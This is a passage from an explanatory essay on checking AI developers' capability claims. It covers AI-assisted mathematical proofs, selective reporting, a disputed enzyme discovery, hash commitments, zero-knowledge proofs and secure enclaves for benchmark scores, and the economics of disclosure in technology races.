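The model also built on a lot of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth, and finding a smooth one was the remaining obstacle. OpenAI's researchers also steered the work. After their agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.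 They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The evidence supports a claim that the system, with expert direction, overcame an obstacle that had stopped specialists, which is impressive but less than solving the problem from scratch.

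On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026), the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal theorem matched the real problem. Until they release the certificate, outsiders can't check the whole argument.

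On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as Lean code and admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists had certified the proof, but three days later the same outlet reported that no outsider had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis. Both reports could be right if the specialists had only checked that the code ran. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state, so comparing the formal statement with it should be much easier than it was for Yang–Mills.

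### How many attempts failed

OpenAI said in August that each of its ten proofs had cost less than $2,000 at the public token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each proof would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and in October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and a family may settle several problems. It could be lower if some of the proofs are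 wrong.

If failed attempts took as long as the published ones, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking each, the model spent about 12,000 hours on all 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours for each family of results. That would still be little time for research mathematics, but it is eleven times the advertised figure. OpenAI didn't publish the computing time for each problem, so outsiders can't check this guess.

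They also can't check how much humans helped. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But OpenAI didn't release the prompts, and a prompt can contain the key idea. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others could run the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result.

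Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because nobody could have reviewed hundreds of research papers by then. Many but not all of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will keep earlier versions public when it corrects a paper, so outsiders can count the mistakes.

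A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first announcement hadn't credited. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

A developer can avoid most suspicion of selective reporting by letting outsiders choose the problems. In the First Proof challenge, experts set ten research-level problems, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) published the attempts, so readers could judge the model's successes against all ten problems. But OpenAI warned that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

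### Contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also has a fixed list of problems. It sets six new ones every July, so a model that finished training before the 2025 or 2026 contest could not have memorised that year's solutions.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, from five complete solutions. OpenAI had hired three former medallists to grade its answers, while Google DeepMind had arranged for the contest's coordinators to grade its answers by the same criteria as the students'. The gold-medal cutoff was 35, so either company would have received a silver if it had lost a single point.

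OpenAI reduced the need to trust its graders by posting its solutions, which any competent mathematician could regrade. But a company that grades its own answers can keep quiet about a bad result, which is harder to do if it arranged official grading before it knew its score.

Neither kind of grading shows how a company got its answers. In an online discussion (Lean community, 2025), a participant noted that OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and no tools or internet access, but that nobody outside the company knew how much computing power it had used. A company could also generate hundreds of answers and submit the best. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and Scientific American discussed this with two of the researchers as a step towards models that don't make things up. No answer is better for a user than a confident wrong one, but the olympiad gives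 zero points for both.

### The enzyme dispute

Biological discoveries are usually harder to check than proofs. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that the system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Researchers already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic's claimed contribution was noticing a repeating pattern of DNA beside its gene. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes.

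Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic then narrowed to 20. Other scientists can look for the repeating pattern in the DNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out takes laboratory work. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, although Anthropic hadn't shown that the system edits genes.

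Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the enzymes for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. He had also used Claude regularly for three years and had given it drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays his account to *The New York Times*. He told the *Times* he worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

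Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports both accounts. This denial is firmer than the one OpenAI gave Buckmaster, but outsiders can't check it.

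If Anthropic is right, Mestre's account strengthens the claim about Claude's ability, because the agents would have independently found in 21 hours something that specialists had taken years to find and considered worth pursuing. If the model had learned from his drafts, the discovery would show very little about that ability. There is no public evidence that it did. An outside evaluator could search Claude's training data for passages from the drafts and read the agents' exact prompts and logs for hints. Until someone does, a rival should treat the result as a real finding whose origin is uncertain.

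### Committing to a result before revealing it

A security flaw in software is often easy to confirm, since the people who maintain the program can test it. But publishing the details before they have fixed it would help attackers. A hash commitment lets a company prove later that it already had a particular document:

1. The company writes up the finding.
2. It adds a long random number to the document.
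3. It puts both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code.
4. It publishes the code and keeps the document and the number secret.
5. After the fix, it publishes the document and the number. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the code matches.

The commitment is hiding if the code reveals nothing useful about the document. It is binding if the company can't find a different document that produces the same code. Nobody knows how to find such a document for a good hash function.

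The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the document's contents. If the document contained only a project's name, the type of flaw and its severity, then with 680 projects, 20 types and four levels of severity there would be only 54,400 possible documents. An attacker could hash them all on a laptop in under a second, find the one that matched, and learn which project to attack. A long random number makes this infeasible because the attacker would have to guess it too.

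Anthropic (2026) uses commitments on its public dashboard of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November its ledger had 7,349 entries, each a code made with the SHA-3-512 hash function. Until Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, readers see only the code and a date. After it reports the flaw, they see its status and severity. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends.

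A code is not evidence of a result until the company reveals the document behind it, because anyone can hash a blank page. A company could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger makes this easier to notice, because withdrawn entries stay on the list with their codes, marked as withdrawn.

The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. Suppose an entry is dated March but first appeared on the page in June. The code shows that Anthropic had the document by June, but readers have to trust Anthropic about March. If another team had published the same flaw in April, the ledger couldn't show who found it first. A rival who wants reliable dates can regularly save copies of the page or look for copies in an independent archive.

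### What the ledger's totals show

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models had flagged a possible flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms had examined it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm had judged it a real flaw |
| Reported | 5,087 | Anthropic or a firm had told the maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers had responded |
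| Patched | 629 | The maintainers had released a fix |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because the reviewed findings weren't a random sample. Anthropic prioritises findings of critical and high severity, and the evidence for those may be stronger or weaker than for the rest. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points, but a large sample doesn't correct for this kind of selection. If the same rate held for the rest, Claude would have found about 35,800 real flaws in total. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the total would be about 21,800, and if one in five were, about 12,300. Anthropic could narrow the range by having the firms review 400 unreviewed candidates chosen at random, which would give the rate to within about 5 points.

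Anthropic also counts real bugs as confirmed findings when somebody had already reported them or when the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for example because the affected code rarely runs. The 94.2% therefore measures how often Claude was right that a bug existed, not how often it found something new and important. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' check, and Anthropic notes that these may include false alarms.

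The 629 patches are the best evidence in the ledger, because maintainers outside Anthropic thought each report worth acting on. They cover 12% of the reported findings, but the other 88% aren't necessarily wrong, since fixes take time. The figures combine several Claude models, so they can't show whether Mythos Preview was a leap in ability. They also don't show what the search cost or how many programs the models examined without finding anything.

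Commitments could help mathematicians too. Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof about the frictionless equations by 22 August and planned to write it up more elegantly. After word of their progress reached OpenAI, they rushed out three papers, one of which Buckmaster called "AI slop" and apologised for. If they had published a commitment to the proof on 22 August, with an independent record of the date, they could have kept writing and later shown that they had the proof by then. OpenAI might still have published first, but nobody would have had to rely on either side's account of the dates.

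## Proving a score without revealing the model

A company can commit to a hidden model by publishing a hash of its weights, just as it can commit to a hidden document, but the hash doesn't show what the model can do. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model behind the hash scored, for example, 70% on a particular test, without revealing the weights. Researchers did this for tiny models in 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic published software that can prove that a model with 400 billion weights produced a given short answer.

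### From hidden weights to a public score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out a complete scheme. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no conversation between the two sides. The developer goes through five steps:

1. It publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It picks a public test set and runs the model on it in the usual way.
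3. It uses software to turn the model into a circuit, a long list of conditions that all hold only if every step of the arithmetic was right.
4. For each question, it makes a proof that weights with the published hash turn this question into this answer.
5. It combines the proofs into a score.

Step 3 requires whole numbers. Suppose the model multiplies 0.37 by 0.52. The software stores these as 37 and 52 hundredths. Their product, 1,924, is in ten-thousandths, so the software divides it by 100 and keeps 19, with a remainder of 24. The circuit then contains two conditions: 37 × 52 must equal 100 × 19 + 24, and the remainder must be between 0 and 99. Without the second condition, someone could cheat by claiming 18 with a remainder of 124. For operations other than simple sums and products, the circuit can check that the input and output appear together in a fixed table. South and colleagues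 needed about 9.4 million conditions for nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 weights.

Step 5 takes the least work if the developer publishes all the proofs with the model's answers and lets anyone add up the score. Outsiders can then also check the answers for other things, such as bias, but rivals can use them for distillation. To prevent that, the developer can keep the answers hidden and publish only the total score, with one more proof that it was calculated correctly from the answers and the answer key. This is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a coding test, because the developer also has to prove that the hidden programs ran correctly.

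A customer can later send an answer back to the developer and ask for a proof that the same weights produced it. The developer can make proofs after replying, so the proofs don't delay its answers.

### What a proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the check succeeds. Soundness means that if the claim is false, a cheater has almost no chance of passing. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

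*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a stronger form of soundness, in which anyone who can produce an accepted proof must hold weights that fit it. A capability claim needs this form because the company is claiming to have such a model. The paper defines a proof as zero knowledge if a program without the weights could produce messages that look just like the real ones. The real messages therefore can't reveal the weights.

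This protection covers only the proof. The score is public, and the company may publish the answers too. South and colleagues' scheme also reveals the model's general design. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's system, FlashProve, does too, and an attacker might learn something about the weights from how long a proof takes to make.

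### Checking a sum without redoing it

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the products. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets someone check such a total with far less work than calculating it. Many newer proof systems rely on this protocol.

Take four weights, 2, 3, 1 and 4, and four inputs, 5, 1, 2 and 3. The products are 10, 3, 2 and 12, so the developer claims a total of 27. Label the four positions with two digits, a and b, each 0 or 1. These formulas give the right weight w and input x for each position:

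w(a, b) = 2 − a + b + 2ab

x(a, b) = 5 − 3a − 4b + 5ab

The formulas also work for other values of a and b, and the protocol makes use of that:

1. The developer adds up the products for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result as a formula in a: 13 − 4a + 5a². The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 13 and 14, and confirms that they add up to 27.
2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 3. The formula gives 46, so the developer must now show that the products at a = 3 add up to 46.
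3. The developer sends a formula for those products: 4 − 39b + 77b². At b = 0 and b = 1 it gives 4 and 42, which add up to 46.
4. The checker picks a random value for b, say 2, and the formula gives 234.
5. The checker works out w(3, 2) = 13 and x(3, 2) = 18. Their product is 234, so the checker accepts.

Suppose the developer claims 28. It could send 13 − 3a + 5a², which passes the first check because 13 + 15 = 28. But at a = 3 this gives 49, and the true figure is 46, so the developer has to lie again. It could send 4 − 36b + 77b², which passes the next check but gives 240 at b = 2. The checker still gets 13 × 18 = 234 and rejects the claim.

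The cheat would succeed only if the checker happened to pick a value where the false and true formulas agree, and two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most. Real systems choose from a very large range of numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses more than 10³⁷ possible values, and puts the overall chance of a false proof at about 1 in 10³¹.

Each doubling of the list adds only one round, so a million products take 20 rounds. In practice, the developer gets the numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for a checker to pick them. It can't control the hash output, so anyone can check the proof later.

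In step 5 the checker needs a value that depends on the secret weights. A special kind of commitment lets the developer disclose the formula's value at that one point and prove that it matches the committed weights. Without masking, the protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because each message depends on the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and so recommends the current version for open-weight models. To hide the weights, a developer has to mask the messages with random numbers.

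### What proofs cost

Checking a proof of this type takes little work, but producing one takes the developer a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) says that making the proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. The newest systems require much less work.

The table's figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from Anchuri and colleagues. Those for ZKTorch come from *DiFR* (2025), and those for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg reports the figures for Sable and zkGPT, a 2025 system.

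| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | One output token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s | Must hold a 219 GB key |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | GPU |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2-7B | One output token | 2,646 s | — | — | One server |
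| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One pass through the model | 22 s | — | — | CPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | A 1,024-token request | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | One H100 GPU |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and a FlashProve proof normally covers only the one token that follows the text. Sable checks every token of a reply but doesn't hide the weights. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

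Most of these figures come from the systems' own makers. Anthropic and Solberg have published their code, so others can repeat the measurements. The start-up Attestable has reported 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted in August that outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks.

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to read the same text, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. No company would use that much computation for every chatbot reply, but a company only has to prove a benchmark score once.

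### The cost of a whole benchmark

Anchuri and colleagues say that zkLLM takes around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Proving the answers to a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 500 × 15 minutes, or 125 hours. The proofs don't depend on one another, so 125 machines could finish in an hour.

Long answers take a long time to prove if the developer has to prove each token separately. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model of this size. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18.6 days, and proving 500 such answers would take about 25 years on one machine.

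A developer can cover a whole answer with one proof instead of proving each token separately, because a language model reading a finished answer predicts the next token at every position in a single pass. With Sable, proving 500 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, including the questions, would take about 13 hours on one GPU. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the whole test would cost $32. A checker would have to download about 70 GB and run one processor core for under three hours.

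Modern reasoning models may write far more than that. Sable needs 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and roughly half of the work at that length comes from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the earlier ones. That half grows with the square of the length. For ten times as many tokens, a rough estimate is

199 × 10 + 199 × 100 ≈ 21,900 seconds,

or about six hours per answer. A test with 500 answers of that length would take 127 days on one GPU and cost about $7,600 at the same hourly price. This assumes that somebody solves the memory problem, as the 16,384-token proof already filled three quarters of the GPU's memory.

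The cost of proving a frontier model's score depends mainly on how many weights the model uses per token, so it is lower than the total number of weights suggests. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses about three times as many weights per token as Maverick, so at FlashProve's speed for each active weight, a developer could prove about 36 of its tokens per second. The true cost for a frontier model could be several times higher, because the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, and Sable was much less efficient with a mixture-of-experts model than with ordinary ones. Even so, ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $26,098 without any proof, and a developer could probably afford to prove its score on one important test.

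The developer could also prove only some of its answers. Suppose it commits to all 500 answers, and an outsider then picks 100 at random for it to prove. If the developer had changed 25 wrong answers to right ones, adding 5 points to its score, the chance that the sample missed all 25 would be about 0.3%. At zkLLM's 15 minutes per proof, proving 100 answers would take 25 hours, compared with 125 hours for all 500. The developer has to commit before the sample is picked, because if it knew the sample in advance, it could change only answers outside it.

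### An integer copy of the model

AI companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Solberg explains that the results can change slightly depending on the software, how many requests the chip handles at once and the order in which it adds numbers. Proof systems therefore tend to replace the model with a copy that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

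The copy doesn't behave exactly like the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version of Maverick with the integer copy, and none matched the copy's first choice at every token. A developer that wants to prove its test answers afterwards therefore has to run the test on the copy rather than on the ordinary version.

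The copy's score may be close to the original's. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Yet the copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Differences of that size matter to a company competing for first place on a leaderboard, but they matter less to a rival, because the developer also has the copy, which did achieve its score.

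*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, proposes checking the floating-point model itself. The developer commits to a record of its calculation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for small rounding differences. If half of the pieces are wrong, 20 random checks will miss the fraud about one time in a million.

Song designed this check to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model than the one they sell. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, and Song says it won't reliably catch a few altered tokens once the provider has run the full calculation. Someone who wanted to inflate a benchmark score would run the full model and then change a "B" to a "C" wherever "C" was the right answer. Checks of this kind may protect customers well, but a rival judging a score needs a proof of every token in the answers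 it samples.

### Secure enclaves

A developer can avoid most of the cost by running the test inside a secure enclave, where the model does its normal calculations and the hardware certifies what ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge that works like this:

1. The enclave starts up from a published set of software. A chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
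2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and make sure that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a certificate that links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The certificate goes into a public log.

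An enclave can run a model on test questions without showing them to the developer. A zero-knowledge proof can't offer this, because whoever makes the proof needs both the hidden model and the questions. ARC Prize could therefore use an enclave to test a closed model on its unpublished games without sending them to the developer.

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The model ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Their introduction gives 21.7 times, but that covers only the move from a GPU to an ordinary processor, and the enclave then roughly doubles the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% on the GPU.

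Even this slow prototype could produce 500 answers of 2,000 tokens each in about six days, for $58. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100. They noted in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet spread a model over several GPUs, which the largest models need.

Readers of the certificate have to trust Amazon, which made the hardware, because anyone who controlled its signing key could certify anything. They also have to trust the software, although anyone can inspect and rebuild it. Finally, they have to trust that nobody tampered with the machine, even though researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of secure hardware. noze points out that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that tests its model on its own machines has the best opportunity for such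 an attack, so a sceptical rival should want the test run on somebody else's premises.

Governments may find this hardest to accept. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a certificate that depends on an American company's key, but they could check a mathematical proof on their own computers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which certificate to trust. But the developer's weights would then be exposed if any one of those products failed, and a leading developer probably worries more about theft than about people doubting its score.

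Song's more practical objection is that this method ties developers to particular chips. It doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs.

### What a proven score leaves open

Neither method shows that the model hadn't seen the test. A company could train a model on the answers, commit to it and give a valid proof of a perfect score. But if the company publishes the model's hash before outsiders write the questions, the model can't have trained on them.

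A proof of a benchmark score should show that the model was run with a prompt everyone can read, because a hidden prompt could contain the answer key. Song's design keeps a provider's prompts secret, which is sensible for a commercial chatbot but not for a benchmark.

A company could also inflate a proven score through luck or selection. Many models choose each token partly at random, and a company that controls the randomness can rerun a question until the model answers correctly. Sable prevents this by tying the random choices to a number that the customer supplies, and FlashProve avoids it by always taking the model's top-ranked token. But a company could still test ten models, or one model on ten benchmarks, and publish only the proof of the best score. South and colleagues add that a proven score is only as useful as the test behind it.

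A developer could still prove a score for one model and sell customers another, much as Meta advertised a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download. To rule that out, the developer has to prove that the answers it sells came from the scored model, or run its service in an enclave that certifies this.

Finally, the software could be wrong. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's design is sound, and wrote one checking program in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean version and the code people run all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

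We can estimate a proof's value to a rival with the earlier example, in which 30 of 100 labs are strong, and strong labs pass the test 95% of the time and weak labs 10%. If a fifth of the labs that fail falsely announce a pass, about 29 strong labs and 20 weak ones will claim to have passed, and a rival who hears such a claim should put the chance that the lab is strong at about 0.60. If every lab has to prove its result, the false claims disappear and the estimate rises to 0.80. Raising it further would take a better test, however good the cryptography is.

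Anthropic built a prover, FlashProve, but tested it on Meta's open-weight model and not on Claude. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and hasn't announced any use of it in its commercial services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to adopt it. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would also rule out most of the tests that companies now advertise. The academics who built the enclave prototype also used an open-weight model from Meta. In both cases outsiders could have downloaded the model and run the test themselves, so neither method has yet been used to convince anyone of a score for a model they couldn't obtain.

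## Estimating what a disclosure gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides a model's weights, but anyone who checks it learns that somebody has built a model with the claimed capability. Every other way of proving the claim reveals at least as much. To choose a method, a developer has to estimate how much time each would save its rivals, starting with the time saved just by knowing that the capability is possible.

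### News that something is possible

OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour of a result, without knowing the method. Such news is most useful to a rival that had nearly given up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that lose confidence as they work without success on a problem that may have no solution.

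Suppose both firms start out 50% sure that the problem is solvable, and a solvable problem would take either of them a year on average. If a firm that succeeds says so at once, then after t years of silence each firm's confidence is

e^(−2t) / (e^(−2t) + 1).

Without an announcement, a rival's confidence falls from about 50% in the first week to 27% after six months and 12% after a year. An announcement raises it to 100%. The increase is larger after a year, when the rival may have been about to stop.

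In the model, firms disclose solutions they find early but keep later ones secret, hoping that the other firm will quit. Silence late in a race is therefore weaker evidence of failure than silence early on. A firm that discloses in the model also hands over its solution, so a firm that only announces it has one gives away less than the model implies. An announcement gives away even less when everyone already expects it, as when a lab's next AI model beats its last one on a familiar benchmark.

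### Hints about method

A firm can use the news that a rival has found a better method, even without learning what the method is. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) analyses firms that can either finish a product with an established method or first look for a faster one.

Suppose finishing with the established method takes 24 months on average. Finding the better method takes 10 months, and finishing with it takes another 8. Two firms start by looking for the better method, and only the first to finish gets the prize. Once one of them has found it, the other has two options:

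- If it keeps looking, it has four chances in nine of finding the method before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of winning, which comes to 22%.
- If it goes back to the established method, it has a 25% chance.

The second firm will switch only if it knows that the leader has the better method. Announcing the discovery therefore lowers the leader's chance of winning the prize by about 3 percentage points, a loss of $28 million on a $1 billion prize. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal such discoveries when the prize is very large and patents give weak protection against a rival that made the same discovery independently. This finding applies only loosely to frontier labs, which rely mostly on secrecy instead of patents, but their prize is certainly large.

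Secrets also leak without any announcement. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), which used data from 100 American firms, found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Copying a product still takes time and money, even for a rival that knows how it works. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it originally and took about 70% as long.

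Building on someone else's ideas takes even longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long firms took to cite other firms' work, and the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

AI companies seem to catch up much faster. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, showing users only summaries of the model's reasoning, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Outsiders can't tell how much of that speed came from DeepSeek's own research, from the news that such a model was possible, or from OpenAI's outputs.

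These delays matter because a developer that discloses a secret loses only the time until rivals would have found out anyway. If rivals would have needed four months, the developer gives up four months of secrecy. Developers therefore lose less by disclosing in a field where secrets don't last.

### The size of the lead

A credible score also shows a rival how far behind it is, which may make the rival either relax or hurry. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state can make its version safer by giving up some performance, which lowers both its chance of winning and the chance that its version causes a disaster that would hurt both states. When the model's measure of enmity is 0.9, a state values a safe victory by the other side only a tenth as much as its own.

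Take the extreme case in which the state with the better performance always wins. Set enmity at 0.9, and let each state's capability be anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal probability. The model's formulas then give the winner's safety level, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster:

- If each state knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is its capability divided by 1.9, up to a maximum of 1.
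- If both capabilities are public, its safety is its lead divided by 0.9, again up to 1.

| Leader's capability | Other state's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are secret | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 21% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 21% | 89% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but one that knows its rival is just behind would lose the race if it gave up almost any performance for safety. Averaged over every possible pair of states, the risk is 30% if capabilities are secret and 38% if they are public.

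Publicity is safer on average when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' comparison, it is safer when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65% chance of winning. Nobody knows whether AI is above or below that threshold. Several companies' models score within a few points of each other, so if small leads decide who wins, showing exactly how close the companies are could be dangerous.

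The paper illustrates its argument with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles, believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In 1961 American officials learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can't have been the only cause.

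Two other cases fit the model better. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the race was close, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

Secrecy makes it harder for competitors to slow down together, even if they all want to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can limit their progress to the speed at which safety research advances. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and each firm's internal progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races will gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Cheating becomes more tempting the longer progress stays hidden.

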